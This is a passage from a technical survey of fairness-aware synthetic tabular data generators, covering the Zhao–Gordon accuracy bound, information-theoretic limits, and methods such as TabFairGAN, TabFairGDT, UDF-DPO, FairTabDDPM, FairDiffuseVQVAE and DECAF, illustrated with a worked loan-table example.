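FLDGM's decoder receives S along with each new latent vector, so, like the decoder of a conditional autoencoder, it can restore group differences even if Z is independent of S. Z's independence from S therefore can't by itself explain FLDGM's near-zero gaps on Adult.

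*FairDiffuseVQVAE* does not modify the latent space, to avoid having a fairness term compete with reconstruction during training. Its autoencoder produces a first version of each row, and a diffusion model refines the columns given that version and a chosen value of the protected attribute. The owner can therefore choose how many rows to generate for each group, but that choice alone doesn't change the differences between the groups. If the owner generated 500 rows for each group in the loan table, 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 would still repay.

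All these methods remove only the attributes that someone has named. An encoder trained to hide sex may still encode race or age, and a data owner who never recorded ethnicity can't include it in the loss. Users of Creager and colleagues' method can choose which of several attributes to remove, but only from those assigned a coordinate during training. FairTFM is more flexible, since a user can mark a new attribute without retraining if the past records contain it. Separate penalties for sex and race aren't enough either, because a latent number can be independent of each attribute but still carry information about their combination.

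## What group parity costs in accuracy and information

Removing group information from a latent space usually lowers accuracy, and part of that loss would occur with any method. If 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 repay, a lender who approves both groups at the same rate must make some mistakes, however good its data are. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a lower limit on those mistakes.

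### The Zhao–Gordon bound

Write p₀ and p₁ for the two groups' base rates, π₀ and π₁ for their approval rates, and e₀ and e₁ for their error rates, the share of each group that the lender misclassifies. Then

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − |π₀ − π₁|.

The error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the demographic parity gap.

The proof has two steps. Within a group, the approval rate can differ from the base rate only because of mistakes. Each loan to a defaulter raises the number of approvals above the number of repayers by one, each refusal of a repayer lowers it by one, and correct decisions leave it unchanged. So |p₀ − π₀| ≤ e₀ and |π₁ − p₁| ≤ e₁. Now place the four rates on a line. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from p₀ to p₁ is no longer than the route through π₀ and π₁:

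|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − π₀| + |π₀ − π₁| + |π₁ − p₁| ≤ e₀ + |π₀ − π₁| + e₁.

Subtracting the approval gap from both ends gives the bound.

In the loan table, exact parity means the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.30, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more. A lender who knew exactly who would repay would reach this limit by approving 45% of each group, repayers first. In group 0, the lender would refuse repayers who make up 15% of the group. In group 1, only 30% would repay, so the lender would also approve defaulters who make up another 15%.

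Other approval rates between 30% and 60% reach the same limit but distribute the mistakes differently:

| Approved in each group | Error rate, group 0 | Error rate, group 1 | Mistakes among 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0 | 210 |
| 45% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 150 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.30 | 90 |

The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. A lender who wants parity at the highest overall accuracy would choose the last row, where every mistake is a loan to someone in the smaller group who won't repay it.

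Zhao and Gordon prove a similar bound for latent representations, replacing the approval gap with the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of latent vectors. If the best possible probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.55, that distance is 0.10. In the loan example, the two groups' error rates then add up to at least 0.20 for any classifier trained on Z.

The proof holds for any type of classifier, any columns and any amount of data. It assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, and it gives equal weight to refusing an applicant who would repay and approving one who would default. The bound is only a minimum, and with ordinary columns a lender may make far more mistakes than it requires. For example, the loan classifier from earlier sections has an approval gap of 0.331, which puts the bound below zero, but its error rates add up to 0.283.

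### How much information independence removes

A generator has to reproduce whole rows, so its owner also needs to know how much of a row survives when Z is independent of S. Let X be the row that the encoder receives and Y the outcome. Then

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; Y, S) = I(Z; S) + I(Z; Y | S) = I(Z; Y | S) ≤ I(X; Y | S).

The first step holds because Z has at least as much information about Y and S together as about Y alone. The second splits that information into two parts, one of which, I(Z; S), is zero because Z and S are independent. The last holds because an encoder can't add information. Z therefore gives a lender at most as much information about repayment as the row would add for someone who already knows the group. In the loan table, district and repayment are unrelated within each group, so a group-independent code for the district can't help predict repayment.

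Putting X in place of Y gives the loss of information about the row itself. If H(X) is the entropy of X, its total uncertainty in bits, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | S) = H(X) − I(X; S).

If a latent representation Z is independent of the protected attribute S, it loses at least I(X; S) bits of the information in the data X, where I(X; S) is the mutual information between X and S. District, for example, has an entropy of 0.96 bits and shares 0.24 bits with group, so Z can keep at most 0.72 bits of information about district.

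The actual loss is larger. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, found the exact maximum for a yes-or-no outcome when the row determines both outcome and group:

largest I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − |p₀ − p₁| · H(S).

For repayment, the maximum is 1.00 − 0.30 × 0.88 = 0.74 bits, a loss of 0.26 bits. The simpler inequality guarantees only that the loss is at least 0.06 bits. For district, where the groups differ by 60 points, the same formula gives a maximum of 0.43 bits.

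A code with three values achieves this. One value goes to 20% of each group, all northerners, and another to 20% of each group, all southerners. The remaining 60% of each group share the third value, which stands for "north" in group 0 and "south" in group 1. The following table compares it with other codes:

| Code | Encoder sees the group | Bits about district from Z alone | From Z and group together |
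|---|---|---|---|
| The district itself (not independent of group) | No | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Any independent code | No | 0 | 0.24 |
| Whether applicants live in their group's more common district | Yes | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| The three-value code | Yes | 0.43 | 0.96 |

An encoder that receives only the district has to encode northerners and southerners identically, because any difference would reveal information about their group. It therefore discards all the information in the district column.

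In the last two rows, a decoder that receives S recovers every district exactly. The functional representation lemma, which *On Information Theoretic Fairness* (2024) extends, shows that any data and any protected attribute have a code that is independent of the attribute but determines the data completely when combined with it. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) derives limits for codes that may leak up to a set amount of information about S. Allowing some leakage cannot reduce the amount of useful information achievable, since fully independent codes are still allowed.

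Gupta and colleagues argue that rewarding an encoder for I(Z; Y) works directly against parity when outcome and group are related, because some of what predicts Y also predicts S. They instead reward I(Z; Y | S), the information that Z adds about the outcome once the group is known. But they acknowledge that this can favour codes that are useful only in combination with S. One example is the code that records whether someone lives in their group's more common district. Alone it contains 0.08 bits about the district, so a lender who may not use the group column gains little from it.

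### Why an accurate table can't also have equal outcomes

A decoder that receives S can reproduce the real table exactly, but it then also reproduces the repayment gap of 0.30. To close the gap, the share of rows that have to change in one group plus the share in the other must be at least 0.30. This bound follows from the triangle inequality, as in the proof, with the synthetic table's repayment rates in place of the approval rates and these shares in place of the error rates.

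With group sizes fixed, the smallest change that equalizes repayment rates is to turn 90 of group 1's defaulters into repayers, which alters 9% of the table. If the overall repayment rate also has to stay at 51%, the owner must change 126 rows, half of them in each group. Making district and repayment jointly independent of group requires changing at least 180 rows. A better generator can avoid unnecessary changes but not these. The data owner therefore has to decide whether the table should describe the real applicants or a population with equal outcomes.

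### Criteria and datasets with a lower cost

The bound applies to demographic parity. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, point out that a perfect classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and equal error rates. A lender that approved exactly the people who repay would meet both criteria, but would fail demographic parity if the groups repaid at different rates.

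Their encoder therefore aligns the groups' latent vectors among repayers and, separately, among defaulters. If the alignment is exact, every classifier trained on Z satisfies equalized odds, and its approval gap can't exceed the base-rate gap. The bound on errors can then fall to zero.

Imperfect classifiers may still have to lose some accuracy to equalise error rates between groups. On an imbalanced dataset, the method was the only one tested that equalised error rates, and doing so reduced its accuracy. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) explains that if nobody can improve predictions for the group with more errors, the only way to equalise error rates is to make predictions worse for the other group. It also cites studies in which collecting more data, or accounting for bias in existing data, improved both accuracy and fairness.

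The bound is zero when the groups have equal base rates. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor, 2024) found that parity hardly reduced performance on a law school dataset where the predicted probabilities had similar distributions in both groups. It reduced performance more on health and crime datasets, where the distributions differed.

Parity can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. Suppose 40% of each group repays, but the lender's columns identify every repayer in group 0 and contain no information about repayment in group 1. The most accurate rule approves 40% of group 0 and nobody in group 1. Approving a random 40% of group 1 restores parity but raises that group's error rate from 40% to 48%.

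### If the recorded outcomes are biased

All these costs are measured against recorded outcomes. Michael Wick and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is false if the test data are as biased as the training data. According to *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), they simulated fair labels for the test set and found that fairness and accuracy rose together.

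Suppose that 60% of group 1 repays, as in group 0, but clerical errors list half of its repayers as defaulters, so the table shows a repayment rate of 30%. A classifier that predicted true repayment perfectly would have no approval gap, but 90 of its decisions would count as mistakes when tested against the table. A classifier that matched the table would score 100% accuracy on that test while refusing those 90 people, all of whom repay.

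Testing the argument on real data requires both biased and less biased labels for the same people, and such datasets are rare. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) use one covering 856 school students. They train classifiers on people's guesses about how the students would do, then score the predictions against the actual results, so that a classifier is not necessarily penalized for correcting a biased guess. The dataset is small, and the actual results may also contain some bias. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) cite earlier controlled experiments with both kinds of label as support for Wick's argument.

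Biased labels can also distort the fairness metric. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which uses images instead of tables, one experiment increased label corruption from 50% to 75%. The gap measured against the corrupted labels narrowed from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap widened from 5.5% to 17.0%.

The main reply is that a lender can't tell from equal approval rates whose record is wrong. In the example with clerical errors, suppose the lender approves group 1's 90 recorded repayers and, to reach a 60% approval rate, 90 of its 210 recorded defaulters chosen at random. About 39 of those 90 would repay and 51 would not. The lender makes about 103 mistakes, half bad loans and half wrong refusals, compared with 90 for the classifier that followed the biased table.

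Favier and colleagues also show mathematically that minimising a fairness measure doesn't always recover the fair distribution. The result depends on how the bias arose and on what one assumes a fair world looks like. In the loan table, group 1's repayment rate of 30% could be correct, or it could come from mislabelling half of the group's repayers or from leaving five in seven of them out of the data.

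Their theorems allow a partial check. If half of group 1's repayers were mislabelled at random, nobody in that group could have a recorded repayment probability above 50%. If repayers were instead missing at random, the recorded odds of repayment would shrink by the same factor for everyone, and people almost certain to repay would still appear so.

Equal opportunity is more robust to this kind of error. If group 1's repayers are mislabelled at random, those still listed as repayers are a representative sample, so the true-positive rate measured on the table is right. The false-positive rate is wrong because the listed defaulters include people who repay. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that training on biased data under equal opportunity can recover the most accurate classifier for the true data if the labels aren't too noisy and the unaffected group is large enough. Demographic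 parity and equalized odds don't recover it under such broad conditions.

The argument from biased labels doesn't apply where the labels are correct. A default costs the lender money even if past discrimination left the borrower poorer. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object more broadly to research that assumes accuracy and fairness can be measured without regard to history. They also question whether it is reasonable to collect more data on marginalised people, which is one way researchers have improved both accuracy and fairness.

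### Reading a fairness–accuracy frontier

A frontier shows the lowest error possible at each permitted gap between groups. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses it to separate two sources of lost accuracy. The rise in the lowest possible error as the permitted gap shrinks is unavoidable for that data distribution and metric. Any error a trained model has above the frontier, at the model's own gap, comes from the choice of model, its training or a shortage of data.

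For demographic parity, the models on the frontier have a simple form if they may use the group. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, build on earlier proofs that the best rule approves people whose probability of repaying exceeds a threshold specific to their group. In the loan example, the thresholds are

group 0: ½ + λ / (2 × 0.7), group 1: ½ − λ / (2 × 0.3).

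At λ = 0 both groups have a threshold of 0.5, and raising λ narrows the parity gap by moving the thresholds apart. At λ = 0.07 the threshold is 0.55 for group 0 and 0.38 for group 1. Group 1's threshold moves further because the group is smaller, so one percentage point of it is three people, compared with seven in group 0. At these thresholds, narrowing the gap by one more point adds about 0.7 mistakes, whichever group's threshold is moved.

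Sharma and colleagues estimate the whole frontier using only each person's group and probability of a positive outcome. On Adult, those probabilities came from a logistic regression. If such a model is overconfident, the estimated frontier will be too low and other methods will look worse than they are.

Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult shows how to tell the two parts of the cost apart. They trained a network against an adversary that tried to predict sex, and increased the adversary's weight. The base rates were 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, and the last column applies their bound:

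| Weight of the adversary | Demographic parity gap | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

Increasing the weight to 5 cut the gap by more than four-fifths and raised the sum of the error rates by only 0.02. Increasing it further to 50 barely changed the gap but added another 0.065 to the sum. Most of that increase was avoidable, because using the weight-5 model for a random seven-eighths of people and predicting a low income for the rest would reach the same gap of 0.028 with error rates that add up to about 0.31.

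Random mixing of this kind is a useful check on any published curve. Anyone can mix two models and get every combination of gap and error on the straight line between them, so a method that does worse than the line is badly optimised. Zhao, Dan and colleagues use the same idea for representations, and derive a test that proves a representation suboptimal if

I(S; Z) / I(S; Y) + H(Y | Z) / (|p₀ − p₁| · H(S)) > 1.

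In the loan example, a representation that leaks 0.01 bits about group and leaves 0.40 bits of uncertainty about repayment has a score of about 1.7, so it fails the test. This form of the test is correct only if the columns completely determine repayment. If repayment is partly unpredictable, the score also includes uncertainty that the encoder didn't cause.

Researchers disagree about how much existing methods can still improve. Wang and colleagues found that two leading methods came close to the limit for equalized odds on Adult and COMPAS. They trained and tested on the same records to remove sampling error, so the methods would do worse on new data. Kozdoba and colleagues found that an existing method for learning fair representations had clearly higher errors than their computed frontier. But Sharma and colleagues report that this frontier lies below their own in almost all comparisons,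 and argue that it is a looser limit than the true optimum. Some of the gap between the method and the frontier may therefore be unavoidable.

Limited data isn't enough to locate the fairness-accuracy frontier exactly. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) derives worst-case limits on how far a model trained on a finite sample can fall short of the frontier, and shows that the shortfall affects groups unequally.

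Missing data can lower the best accuracy that any classifier can reach under a fairness constraint. When Wang and colleagues deleted 10% of one group's values and up to 70% of the other's, then filled the blanks with each column's most common value, the best achievable accuracy under equalized odds fell, as did the accuracy of the fairness method they tested. A generator that loses detail in a small group's records may have a similar effect. Someone who has only the released table can't recover that detail by choosing a better classifier, but the data owner might avoid the loss by using a better generator.

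## Fairness penalties and balanced sampling

Fairness-aware generators mostly use two techniques. One adds a penalty for group differences during training, and the other controls how many rows the generator draws from each combination of group and outcome. Both can close the gap between groups in a table's labels, but a classifier trained on the table can still treat real people unequally if the table still contains proxies for the group.

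### TabFairGAN's two training phases

TabFairGAN first trains like an ordinary GAN. In a second phase, Rajabi and Garibay add a fairness term to the generator's loss:

loss = −E[C(row)] + λ · (r_a − r_d).

C is the critic's score for realism, and r_a and r_d are the shares of positive outcomes in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups of a generated batch. On an accurate copy of the loan table, the second term would be 0.30λ.

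The loss uses the signed difference, not its absolute value, so it keeps falling if the generator overshoots parity. A batch in which group 1 repays more often than group 0 by 10 percentage points has a lower loss than a batch with equal rates. Only the critic, which still compares the generated rows with real data, and the end of training stop the generator from overshooting. This may be one reason the gap in the synthetic COMPAS tables varied so much between runs.

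Rajabi and Garibay chose the penalty weight, λ, and the length of each training phase separately for each dataset. On Adult, they used 170 passes through the data without the penalty and 30 with λ = 0.5. On COMPAS, they used 40 passes without the penalty and 30 with λ = 2.2. The accuracy of a decision tree on real people fell from 0.816 to 0.773 on Adult and from 0.903 to 0.860 on COMPAS.

*FairFinGAN* (2026), which presents a newer GAN for financial data, describes TabFairGAN as more stable than earlier GANs, but other researchers have had mixed results with it. In *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on TabFairGAN's synthetic data and tested them on real data. On Adult, the demographic parity ratio was 0.554, better than the 0.309 for a classifier trained on real data. On COMPAS, it was 0.448, worse than the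 0.675 from real data. They tuned the learning rate and training length but don't report tuning the penalty weight, so a better setting might have helped.

### TabFairGDT changes only the outcome column

TabFairGDT builds each row one column at a time with decision trees. Each leaf stores how often each value of the next column occurred among the real rows that reached it, and the generator draws from those frequencies. It draws the ordinary columns first, then the protected attribute, then the outcome, and it applies its fairness intervention only to the outcome.

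For each leaf of the outcome tree, the algorithm calculates how reversing the leaf's predicted outcome would change the parity gap and the accuracy. It then selects leaves greedily, starting with the largest reduction in the gap per unit of accuracy lost, until the gap reaches zero. In each selected leaf, it replaces the probability p of a positive outcome with

p′ = (1 − λ)p + λ(1 − p).

Suppose the tree for the loan table splits only on district. It predicts repayment in the north (57%) and default in the south (41% repay), so its gap is 0.60. Reversing either leaf would remove the gap. Reversing the south costs 68 correct predictions and reversing the north costs 88, so the algorithm selects the south. At λ = 1 the southern repayment rate becomes 59%, and a lender who lends whenever repayment is likelier than not approves everyone. At λ = 0.3 the rate becomes only 46%, so the lender still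 refuses the whole south. A leaf's likelier outcome changes only when λ is above 0.5. (*TABFAIRGDT* gives an example in which λ = 1 turns a leaf's 80% into 0%, but its own formula gives 20%.)

The experiments used six datasets, each split into training and test data in three different ways, with λ = 1. The table shows the parity gap and then the AUC of a classifier tested on records of real people. TabularARGN, the generator from MOSTLY AI, also corrects only the outcome.

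| Dataset | Real data | TabFairGDT | TabularARGN | TabFairGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.178 / 0.926 | 0.078 / 0.906 | 0.071 / 0.901 | 0.043 / 0.830 |
| Dutch census | 0.188 / 0.896 | 0.062 / 0.873 | 0.144 / 0.887 | 0.163 / 0.883 |
| Bank marketing | 0.038 / 0.931 | 0.025 / 0.919 | 0.019 / 0.911 | 0.071 / 0.716 |
| KDD census | 0.046 / 0.948 | 0.020 / 0.935 | 0.035 / 0.934 | 0.181 / 0.827 |
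| ACS, Utah | 0.196 / 0.889 | 0.128 / 0.870 | 0.136 / 0.874 | 0.086 / 0.840 |
| ACS, Alabama | 0.111 / 0.857 | 0.066 / 0.844 | 0.038 / 0.838 | 0.025 / 0.822 |

TabFairGDT reduced the gap by 48% on average and AUC by 1.9%. The figures for TabularARGN work out to 42% and 1.9%, and TabularARGN had the smaller gap on three of the six datasets, so TabFairGDT's lead depends heavily on the Dutch census. *TABFAIRGDT* says its averages exclude failed cases, but its figure for TabFairGAN, a 26% increase in the gap, includes the failures on the bank and KDD data. On the other four datasets, TabFairGAN reduced the gap by about 56% and AUC by about 5%, while TabFairGDT reduced the gap by 50%.

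TabFairGDT takes only about a second on an ordinary processor for 10,000 rows with ten columns. It avoids impossible rows, such as a man listed as a wife, because it samples each person's sex based on the columns it has already generated. But this also preserves the links between sex and the other columns, so the method offers no fairness protection when a recipient uses the data to predict one of those columns instead of the outcome.

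### Preference training and mixing in language models

A recipient may want to predict something that the data owner did not anticipate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation*, therefore protect several target columns at once. They start from GReaT, the generator that writes rows as text, built on the small language model GPT-2. The user lists the protected columns S and the columns A that should not depend on them, such as income and education. The new generator q then minimises

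I(S; A) + β · KL(p ‖ q),

where p is the original generator. The first term is the mutual information between the two sets of columns, and the second measures how far q has moved from p. If the first term reaches zero, each column in A is independent of every combination of the protected attributes in the generated table.

Mutual information is usually hard to estimate for many columns, but a language model outputs the probability of each value it writes. The first method, UDF-DPO, uses those probabilities to give each generated row a reward:

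reward = log [q(A) / q(A | S)].

The reward is high when a row's outcome is rarer in its own group than in the whole population. In the loan table, with base-2 logarithms, the reward is 0.77 for a repayer in group 1, 0.29 for a defaulter in group 0, −0.23 for a repayer in group 0 and −0.51 for a defaulter in group 1. The average over all applicants is −0.06, the negative of the mutual information between group and repayment. The method pairs rows whose rewards differ by more than a set amount, then uses direct preference optimisation to fine-tune the model so that the higher-scoring row in each pair becomes more likely relative to the other. It then generates new rows and repeats the process.

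UDF-MIX leaves the language model unchanged and mixes two of its distributions when it generates the columns in A:

q(A | S) = λ · p(A) + (1 − λ) · p(A | S).

A small network computes λ from the person's group and β, so users can change β without retraining. With λ = 0.5 for everyone, the repayment rates in the loan table would be 55.5% and 40.5%, a gap of 15 percentage points, which is half the original. Li and colleagues prove that the remaining mutual information plus the divergence from the original generator can't exceed the original mutual information, which is 0.06 bits in this example.

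On Adult, they trained a neural network on each synthetic table and tested it on two tasks. The earlier methods had been set up only for the first. Gaps are in percentage points, and AUC is multiplied by 100:

| Training data | Income: gap between sexes | AUC | Education: gap between races | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rows | 19.8 | 90.5 | 7.3 | 76.9 |
| GReaT | 17.3 | 89.4 | 7.1 | 74.1 |
| TabFairGAN | 4.2 | 83.4 | 8.1 | 75.0 |
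| UDF-DPO, β = 0.1 | 1.4 | 81.7 | 2.0 | 68.2 |
| UDF-DPO, β = 1 | 9.0 | 86.0 | 5.4 | 71.8 |
| UDF-MIX, β = 0.1 | 6.0 | 86.4 | 3.4 | 72.3 |
| UDF-MIX, β = 1 | 5.5 | 86.4 | 8.0 | 72.1 |

Both new methods can reduce the gap on the second task, which TabFairGAN did not do. But the smallest income gap comes with an accuracy of 76.4%, roughly what a classifier would score by predicting a low income for everyone. UDF-MIX is also hard to control. As β rose from 0.1 to 1 to 10, its education gap went from 3.4 to 8.0 to 3.5, with standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.5 across runs.

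On a dataset of school students, Li and colleagues treated age, sex and both parents' jobs as protected attributes at the same time. UDF-MIX with β = 0.1 narrowed the gap in predicted first-period grades from 8.9 points to 5.3, but AUC fell from 90.3 to 85.1. UDF-MIX trained in about a sixth of the time UDF-DPO needed, but it was worse at filling in missing values. With 40% of the values in the Adult dataset missing, UDF-MIX's accuracy on categorical columns was about 47%, compared with 60% for GReaT and 63% for UDF-DPO with β = 1.

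Li and colleagues describe zero mutual information as a guarantee for any later prediction task, but it covers the generated labels, not a classifier's decisions about real people. In the earlier version of the loan table with an income column, UDF-MIX with λ = 1 and repayment as the only column in A would equalise the groups' repayment rates. A lender who can't see the group column would still approve only high earners, which would leave an approval gap of 0.60 between the groups among real applicants. Adding income to A wouldn't help, because high earners in the generated table would still repay more often and the real groups' incomes would still differ.

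### Balancing group sizes, outcomes or both

Drawing equal numbers from each group is simpler than any of these penalties. But it changes only the group sizes, not P(Y | S), so the repayment rates in the loan table stay at 60% and 30%.

*Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* compares four schemes that add synthetic rows to real ones. In the following table, the middle columns show each scheme applied to the loan table, and the last two columns give the range of parity gaps on real people across the generators tested. Sex is the protected attribute, and the classifiers did not receive it as an input.

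| What the scheme equalises | Group 0: repay / default | Group 1: repay / default | Repayment rates | Gap on Adult | Gap on Dutch census |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (real data) | 420 / 280 | 90 / 210 | 60%, 30% | 0.178 | 0.189 |
| Group sizes | 420 / 280 | 210 / 490 | 60%, 30% | 0.148–0.162 | 0.090–0.189 |
| Outcomes within each group | 420 / 420 | 210 / 210 | 50%, 50% | 0.149–0.189 | 0.157–0.177 |
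| All four combinations | 420 / 420 | 420 / 420 | 50%, 50% | 0.161–0.194 | 0.154–0.178 |
| Outcome rates, at the larger group's level | 420 / 280 | 315 / 210 | 60%, 60% | 0.117–0.152 | 0.155–0.175 |

On the Dutch census, equalising group sizes left the gap at 0.188 or 0.189 with three of the four generators. With the fourth, a tree-based generator, the gap was 0.090, but its table also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 0.819 to 0.702, so lost information may explain the smaller gap. The improvement on Adult was small, and AUC fell from 0.798 to between 0.754 and 0.768.

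Even the schemes that equalised outcome rates left most of the gap. Equalising all four combinations often made the gap slightly larger on Adult. One likely reason is that only about a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes. Raising that share to half makes a classifier predict high incomes more often, which allows a larger difference between the sexes. Matching the larger group's outcome rate worked better on Adult and required fewer synthetic rows.

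Joint balancing makes S and Y independent without changing the size of the groups or the overall outcome rate. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define it as giving each row the weight

P(Y) · P(S) / P(Y, S).

In the loan table, the weights in group 0 are 0.85 for repayers and 1.225 for defaulters, and in group 1 they are 1.7 for repayers and 0.7 for defaulters. These weights bring the repayment rate to 51% in both groups. UDF-DPO uses the logarithms of these weights as its rewards. The resulting table is the same one that UDF-MIX produces at λ = 1 when A contains only repayment, so the income problem remains.

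Schrouff and colleagues explain when joint balancing works. In one experiment, a network had to tell small digits from large ones in images where coloured noise was strongly associated with the answer. Joint balancing reduced the equalized odds gap from 0.539 to 0.018, because the digit's shape depended only on the answer and the colour only on the other attribute. When the colour depended on both, the gap after balancing was 0.554, and the network misclassified almost every image in the worst-off group. Income in the loan example is also related to both group and repayment.

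Even in the favourable case, joint balancing leads to equalized odds on the real population, not demographic parity. If a classifier uses only information that depends on repayment, its true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in both groups. The groups' real repayment rates still differ, so an approval gap remains.

### FairTabDDPM

The diffusion generator of Yang and colleagues, which later work calls FairTabDDPM, uses joint balancing when it draws rows. At each denoising step, the network makes three estimates of the noise: without conditions, given the outcome, and given the protected attribute. With z for the noisy latent vector and ε for an estimate, the model combines them as

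ε(z) + w · {[ε(z, Y) − ε(z)] + μ · [ε(z, S) − ε(z)]}.

The gate μ switches off the influence of S in parts of the vector where S would move the result too far from the estimate given the outcome. To generate a table, the model draws outcomes at their original rate and, independently, draws each protected attribute uniformly. For the loan table, this gives 500 people in each group, with 51% repaying in both. Users can also choose partial balancing on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 5 would leave a label gap of about 0.13.

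On Adult, Bank marketing and COMPAS, classifiers trained on FairTabDDPM's synthetic rows had an average demographic parity ratio of 0.684, compared with 0.462 for real data. The average equalized odds ratio rose from 0.402 to 0.714, and AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.847. Classifiers trained on data from TabSyn, which has no fairness controls, had an AUC of 0.860. FairTabDDPM's tables were much less faithful than TabSyn's, with single-column errors of 11.9% compared with 1.5%. FairTabDDPM also took about 20 minutes to generate a table that TabSyn produced in three seconds.

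Yang and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, replacing the protected columns of the real data with uniform random values. On Adult, this left the parity ratio unchanged at 0.307, so FairTabDDPM's ratio of 0.543 requires changes to other columns. But on COMPAS, random values raised the ratio from 0.675 to 0.790, with an AUC of 0.799. FairTabDDPM had nearly the same ratio on COMPAS (0.800) and a lower AUC (0.734).

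### FairDiffuseVQVAE and parity "by construction"

FairDiffuseVQVAE also draws the protected attribute uniformly, but it does not set the outcome independently. Its diffusion model refines a rough first version of each row given S, and that first version comes from a random set of latent codes. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* describes the result as satisfying demographic parity "by construction". Its own formula for the gap of any yes-or-no rule g on the generated rows shows otherwise:

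gap = |E[g | S = 0] − E[g | S = 1]|.

Group sizes do not appear in this formula, so drawing S evenly can't reduce the gap. If the model has learned the loan table accurately, the gap is 0.30 when g is repayment and 0.60 when g is living in the north.

The paper argues that guidance pulls the two groups' distributions together, but this would require a guidance weight w below 1, and the method specifies w of at least 1. The guided model combines its estimate without S, D₀, and its estimate given S, D_S, as D₀ + w(D_S − D₀). At w = 1, the setting in the experiments, this equals D_S, so the model reproduces each group as it learned it. Values above 1 exaggerate each group's distinctive features. The paper later concedes that it offers no theoretical guarantee.

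Its experiments nonetheless show large improvements over real data. The mean parity ratio over Adult, Bank marketing and COMPAS was 0.702, against 0.462, and the paper reports gains of 47% in that ratio and 100% in the equalized odds ratio over FairTabDDPM. But the figures it quotes for FairTabDDPM match those of plain TabDDPM in every fairness result except the parity ratio on Adult. The results that Yang and colleagues published are very different:

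| Average over three datasets | Parity ratio | Equalized odds ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.462 | 0.402 | 0.891 |
| FairTabDDPM, as quoted in *FairDiffuseVQVAE* | 0.479 | 0.343 | 0.852 |
| FairTabDDPM, as originally published | 0.684 | 0.714 | 0.847 |
| FairDiffuseVQVAE | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.708 |

Compared with the published figures for FairTabDDPM, FairDiffuseVQVAE is about as fair but has a much lower AUC. The differences in fairness are far smaller than the variation between training runs. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the parity ratio ranged from 0.11 to 0.24 across datasets. The comparison also uses different classifiers. Yang and colleagues used boosted decision trees, while *FairDiffuseVQVAE* uses logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever does better on each metric in each run. Its fairness and AUC figures may therefore come from different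 classifiers.

Lost information could explain much of the improvement, since a table can score as fair even if a classifier learns little from it. FairDiffuseVQVAE's best parity ratio, 0.885 on COMPAS, came with an AUC of only 0.609, compared with 0.810 for real data. The generator may lose information because it draws every code with equal probability, while real rows use some combinations of codes far more often than others. The diffusion model therefore starts from rough rows unlike those it trained on.

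The experiments don't control for this. The simplest control would be to sample the same trained model with S in its original proportions. If the parity ratio stayed near 0.70, drawing S evenly would not be the cause of the improvement. Applying the label-noise check from the section on metrics to a TabSyn table until its AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.708 would then show how much of the improvement comes from lost information alone.

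## Cutting causal paths inside the generator

Balancing groups and outcomes still leaves columns such as income connected to both, so a lender's model trained on the table can still treat the groups unequally. Another kind of generator removes those connections by building each row from a causal graph, whose arrows show which columns influence which, and ignoring chosen arrows when it draws the outcome.

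### Generating a row along a graph

DECAF, the 2021 generator from van Breugel and colleagues, is a GAN that follows such a graph. Each column has its own small network, which receives random noise and the values of the column's parents, meaning the columns with arrows pointing to it. The generator therefore learns the joint distribution as a product:

P(X₁, …, X_d) = Πᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

It draws parents before children, and the GAN's second network judges complete rows.

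Adding a few connections to the loan table shows how the cuts differ. In this version, group influences district, income and repayment, and district and income also influence repayment. An applicant's chance of repaying is 24%, plus 20 percentage points for a high income, 20 for living in the north and 6 for belonging to group 0. As before, 70% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 have high incomes, and 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 live in the north. Income and district are unrelated within each group. The repayment rates are still 60% for group 0 and 30% for group 1.

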